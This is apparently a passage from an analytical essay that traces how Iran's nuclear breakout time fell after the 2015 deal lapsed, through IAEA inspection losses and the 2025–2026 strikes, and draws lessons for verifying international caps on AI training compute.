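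On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its remaining commitments, including the extra inspections. That April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants. But the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that inspectors had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

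Estimates of breakout time fell as the programme grew. The two figures for 2020 come from the Arms Control Association, and the others come from American officials.

| Date | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to May 2019 | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months |
| December 2020 | 3 to 4 months |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |

By 2021, a return to the deal's limits probably could not have restored a one-year breakout time. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and dismantled its new centrifuges, but its engineers would still have known how to run better machines. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that State Department officials expected breakout time to be less than a year if Iran returned to the old limits. A compute cap would have the same weakness if a government used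 a lapse in the agreement to discover better algorithms.

Iran would also need more than bomb material to build a weapon. American intelligence estimated in 2015 that the other steps would take about a year, and Iran could take them while it enriched uranium. A State Department official gave the same estimate in 2022, and General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, said "several months" in 2023. So while the published breakout time fell from a year to a week, the time needed to build a weapon may have fallen much less, from about a year to between several months and a year.

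The shorter figure still mattered because a government can hide a weapons workshop more easily than an enrichment plant. Once Iran had made weapons-grade uranium and moved it, outsiders might have lost track of it.

### June 2025

On 9 June the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that Iran's rapid accumulation of highly enriched uranium was a serious concern. Inspectors visited the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June and a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June.

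On the 12th the board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years. Nineteen members voted in favour, 3 voted against and 11 abstained, according to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which the IAEA linked to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The board did not accuse Iran of building a bomb, and it endorsed the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

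The same day, Iran replied that it would open another enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). It told the IAEA that the plant was at Isfahan, and the agency arranged to inspect it the next morning.

Israel attacked on the 13th, and the IAEA cancelled the visit and stopped its inspections. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi answered that Iran had to declare any material it moved.

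The IAEA's September report describes the damage based on satellite images. Israel destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz and badly damaged the underground halls. By 19 June it had also hit an unfinished reactor, a heavy-water plant, and workshops in Tehran and Karaj that made centrifuge parts. By 21 June it had hit another workshop at Isfahan.

The United States joined on the 22nd and struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. On the 23rd Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, and Grossi said he expected very significant damage at Fordow. The attacks ended on the 24th. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

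The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran has verified the uranium's location since.

### Sanctions, a second war and the missing uranium

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned a month later. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, they acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with Washington, resumed full cooperation with the IAEA or accounted for its uranium. The mechanism worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not block it, but inspectors lost access as a result. Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo that September on a way to resume inspections, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement when the sanctions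 returned. In October it declared the 2015 deal over. It formally cancelled the Cairo agreement in November after another critical vote by the IAEA's board, according to Davenport's (2025) *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026, first in Oman and then in Geneva. Iran said they had reached a "general agreement" on the principle of exchanging nuclear restrictions for sanctions relief. Swissinfo's *Iran's Diplomatic Window Is Closing, UN Atomic Watchdog Says* reported that Grossi was working on a plan to inspect the bombed sites but warned on 19 February that there was "not much time". Nine days later the United States and Israel attacked. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which usually carries about a fifth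 of the world's energy shipments.

The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. They disagreed almost at once about what else they had agreed to. Trump announced that Iran had accepted the highest level of inspection permanently, and Tehran replied that it would not admit inspectors to the damaged sites, according to hirado.hu's *Teherán nem engedi be a NAÜ-ellenőröket a megrongálódott nukleáris létesítményekbe* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council over the objections of China, Russia and Niger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

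In November the IAEA said it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb Iranian nuclear sites again, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

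According to CBS News, Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement, and on 4 December he said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense". The American navy is blockading Iran's ports, and Iran is keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed.

The attacks stopped or greatly delayed enrichment. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed it, and Grossi saw no sign in October that Iran was rebuilding the damaged plants. But inspectors were inside Fordow three days before the first bombs fell, and they have not been back in almost 18 months.

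### Did the lost limits or the published clock lead to war?

This history can be read as favouring caps. Nobody bombed Iran's nuclear plants while the limits and the full inspections were in force. Israel attacked seven years after the United States left the deal and more than four years after Iran stopped carrying it out. By then the margin the negotiators had created was gone. Inspectors could no longer visit the enrichment plants every day, and they had last entered the main plant at Natanz 17 days before the attack. Iran could complete a breakout of less than a week between visits that far apart, leaving no time for sanctions or even another inspection.

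The dates fit this reading, but they do not prove it. Before the deal, Iran's breakout time had also been only two or three months, and nobody bombed it then. By 2025, an attack had also become much less risky, because Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence the previous October and had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. The deal's main limits would have started to expire in January 2026 anyway, and Israel might have attacked then even if everyone had complied with them.

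In the other reading, measuring the deal by breakout time made an attack more likely. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that the measure creates the impression that a country must be stopped before it has enough material for one bomb, and that this "may be used as a justification for a military strike". Something similar happened in June 2025, when Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced the attack by saying that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build a weapon within months. A week later the White House press secretary said Iran could complete a weapon within a couple of weeks of deciding to. That was close to the estimated time for enriching the uranium alone, but American officials had estimated that the remaining work on a weapon would take several months to a year.

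A short breakout time did not mean that Iran had decided to build a bomb. American intelligence judged in 2025 that Iran was not building one and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Grossi said later that the IAEA had no information in June 2025 of an organised effort to build one. Crisis Group had pointed out ten years earlier that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without Iran making a dash for a bomb. A dash would also have made little sense. FPRI (2015), an American think tank, argued that a country with material for only one bomb could not test it without using up its whole deterrent.

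Still, officials had reasons for alarm beyond the way they measured the danger. Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60%. In a reply circulated by the IAEA, it argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid this and that inspectors were watching. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why Iran needed so much uranium enriched to that level. Intentions can also change faster than an enrichment plant can be built, so a cautious government will always pay attention to capacity.

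Breakout time probably mattered more as an argument for the wars than as a cause of them. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for the first attack in November 2024, so neither the board's vote nor the intelligence estimate of May 2025 set them in motion. About a week before the second war began in February 2026, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff told Fox News that Iran was "probably a week away" from having bomb-making material, although the 2025 strikes had destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. The better-founded grievances were that inspectors could not verify Iran's stockpile and that Iran had not met a set of American demands. On balance, the loss of limits and inspections did more to bring about the wars than breakout time did, though the United States, one of the attackers, had been the first to abandon the limits.

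The negotiators could have made breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce a bomb's worth of uranium, harder to misuse by publishing it beside the time to a usable weapon and agreeing on what they would do as either one shortened. As Iran's breakout time fell below six months, then three months, then one month, the remaining parties had no agreed step between complaining and restoring every UN sanction at once.

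### Iran's position and China's

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Israel and the United States could expect to survive any retaliation. Even so, Iran has disrupted world energy supplies for nine months. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the February attack a "clear miscalculation" (The National, *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres*, 2026). An attack on Chinese or American data centres would also risk nuclear war. The strikes on Iran are therefore weak evidence that either power would bomb the other for breaching a compute cap, although they may be better evidence of what either would do to a smaller country that breached one.

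A year of warning would also be more useful to the United States and China than it was to the powers that negotiated with Iran. If Iran had raced to build a bomb, Washington would have gained nothing by building more bombs, so its only options would have been diplomacy, sanctions, sabotage and force. A state under a compute cap can respond to a breakout by resuming its own training. The 2015 deal limited only Iran's programme, while a mutual cap would give each side something to lose by leaving. The US withdrawal lifted no limits on the American nuclear programme, and Iran could respond only by breaking the limits on its own.

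The conflict between transparency and security applies more directly to compute caps. Inspectors knew the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in detail before Israel and the United States bombed them. Inspectors never saw the plant at Isfahan, and Iran now has a reason to keep its location secret. There is no public evidence that the attackers used the IAEA's information, and both had excellent intelligence of their own. But like the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the strikes give governments a reason to hesitate before registering their data centres.

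Estimates of breakout time would also be much less reliable for AI. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink. Inspectors could also weigh Iran's stockpile to a fraction of a kilogram, yet Crisis Group found that experts with the same data arrived at different breakout times. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more widely, so a government looking for a reason to attack, or to do nothing, could easily find a figure to support it.
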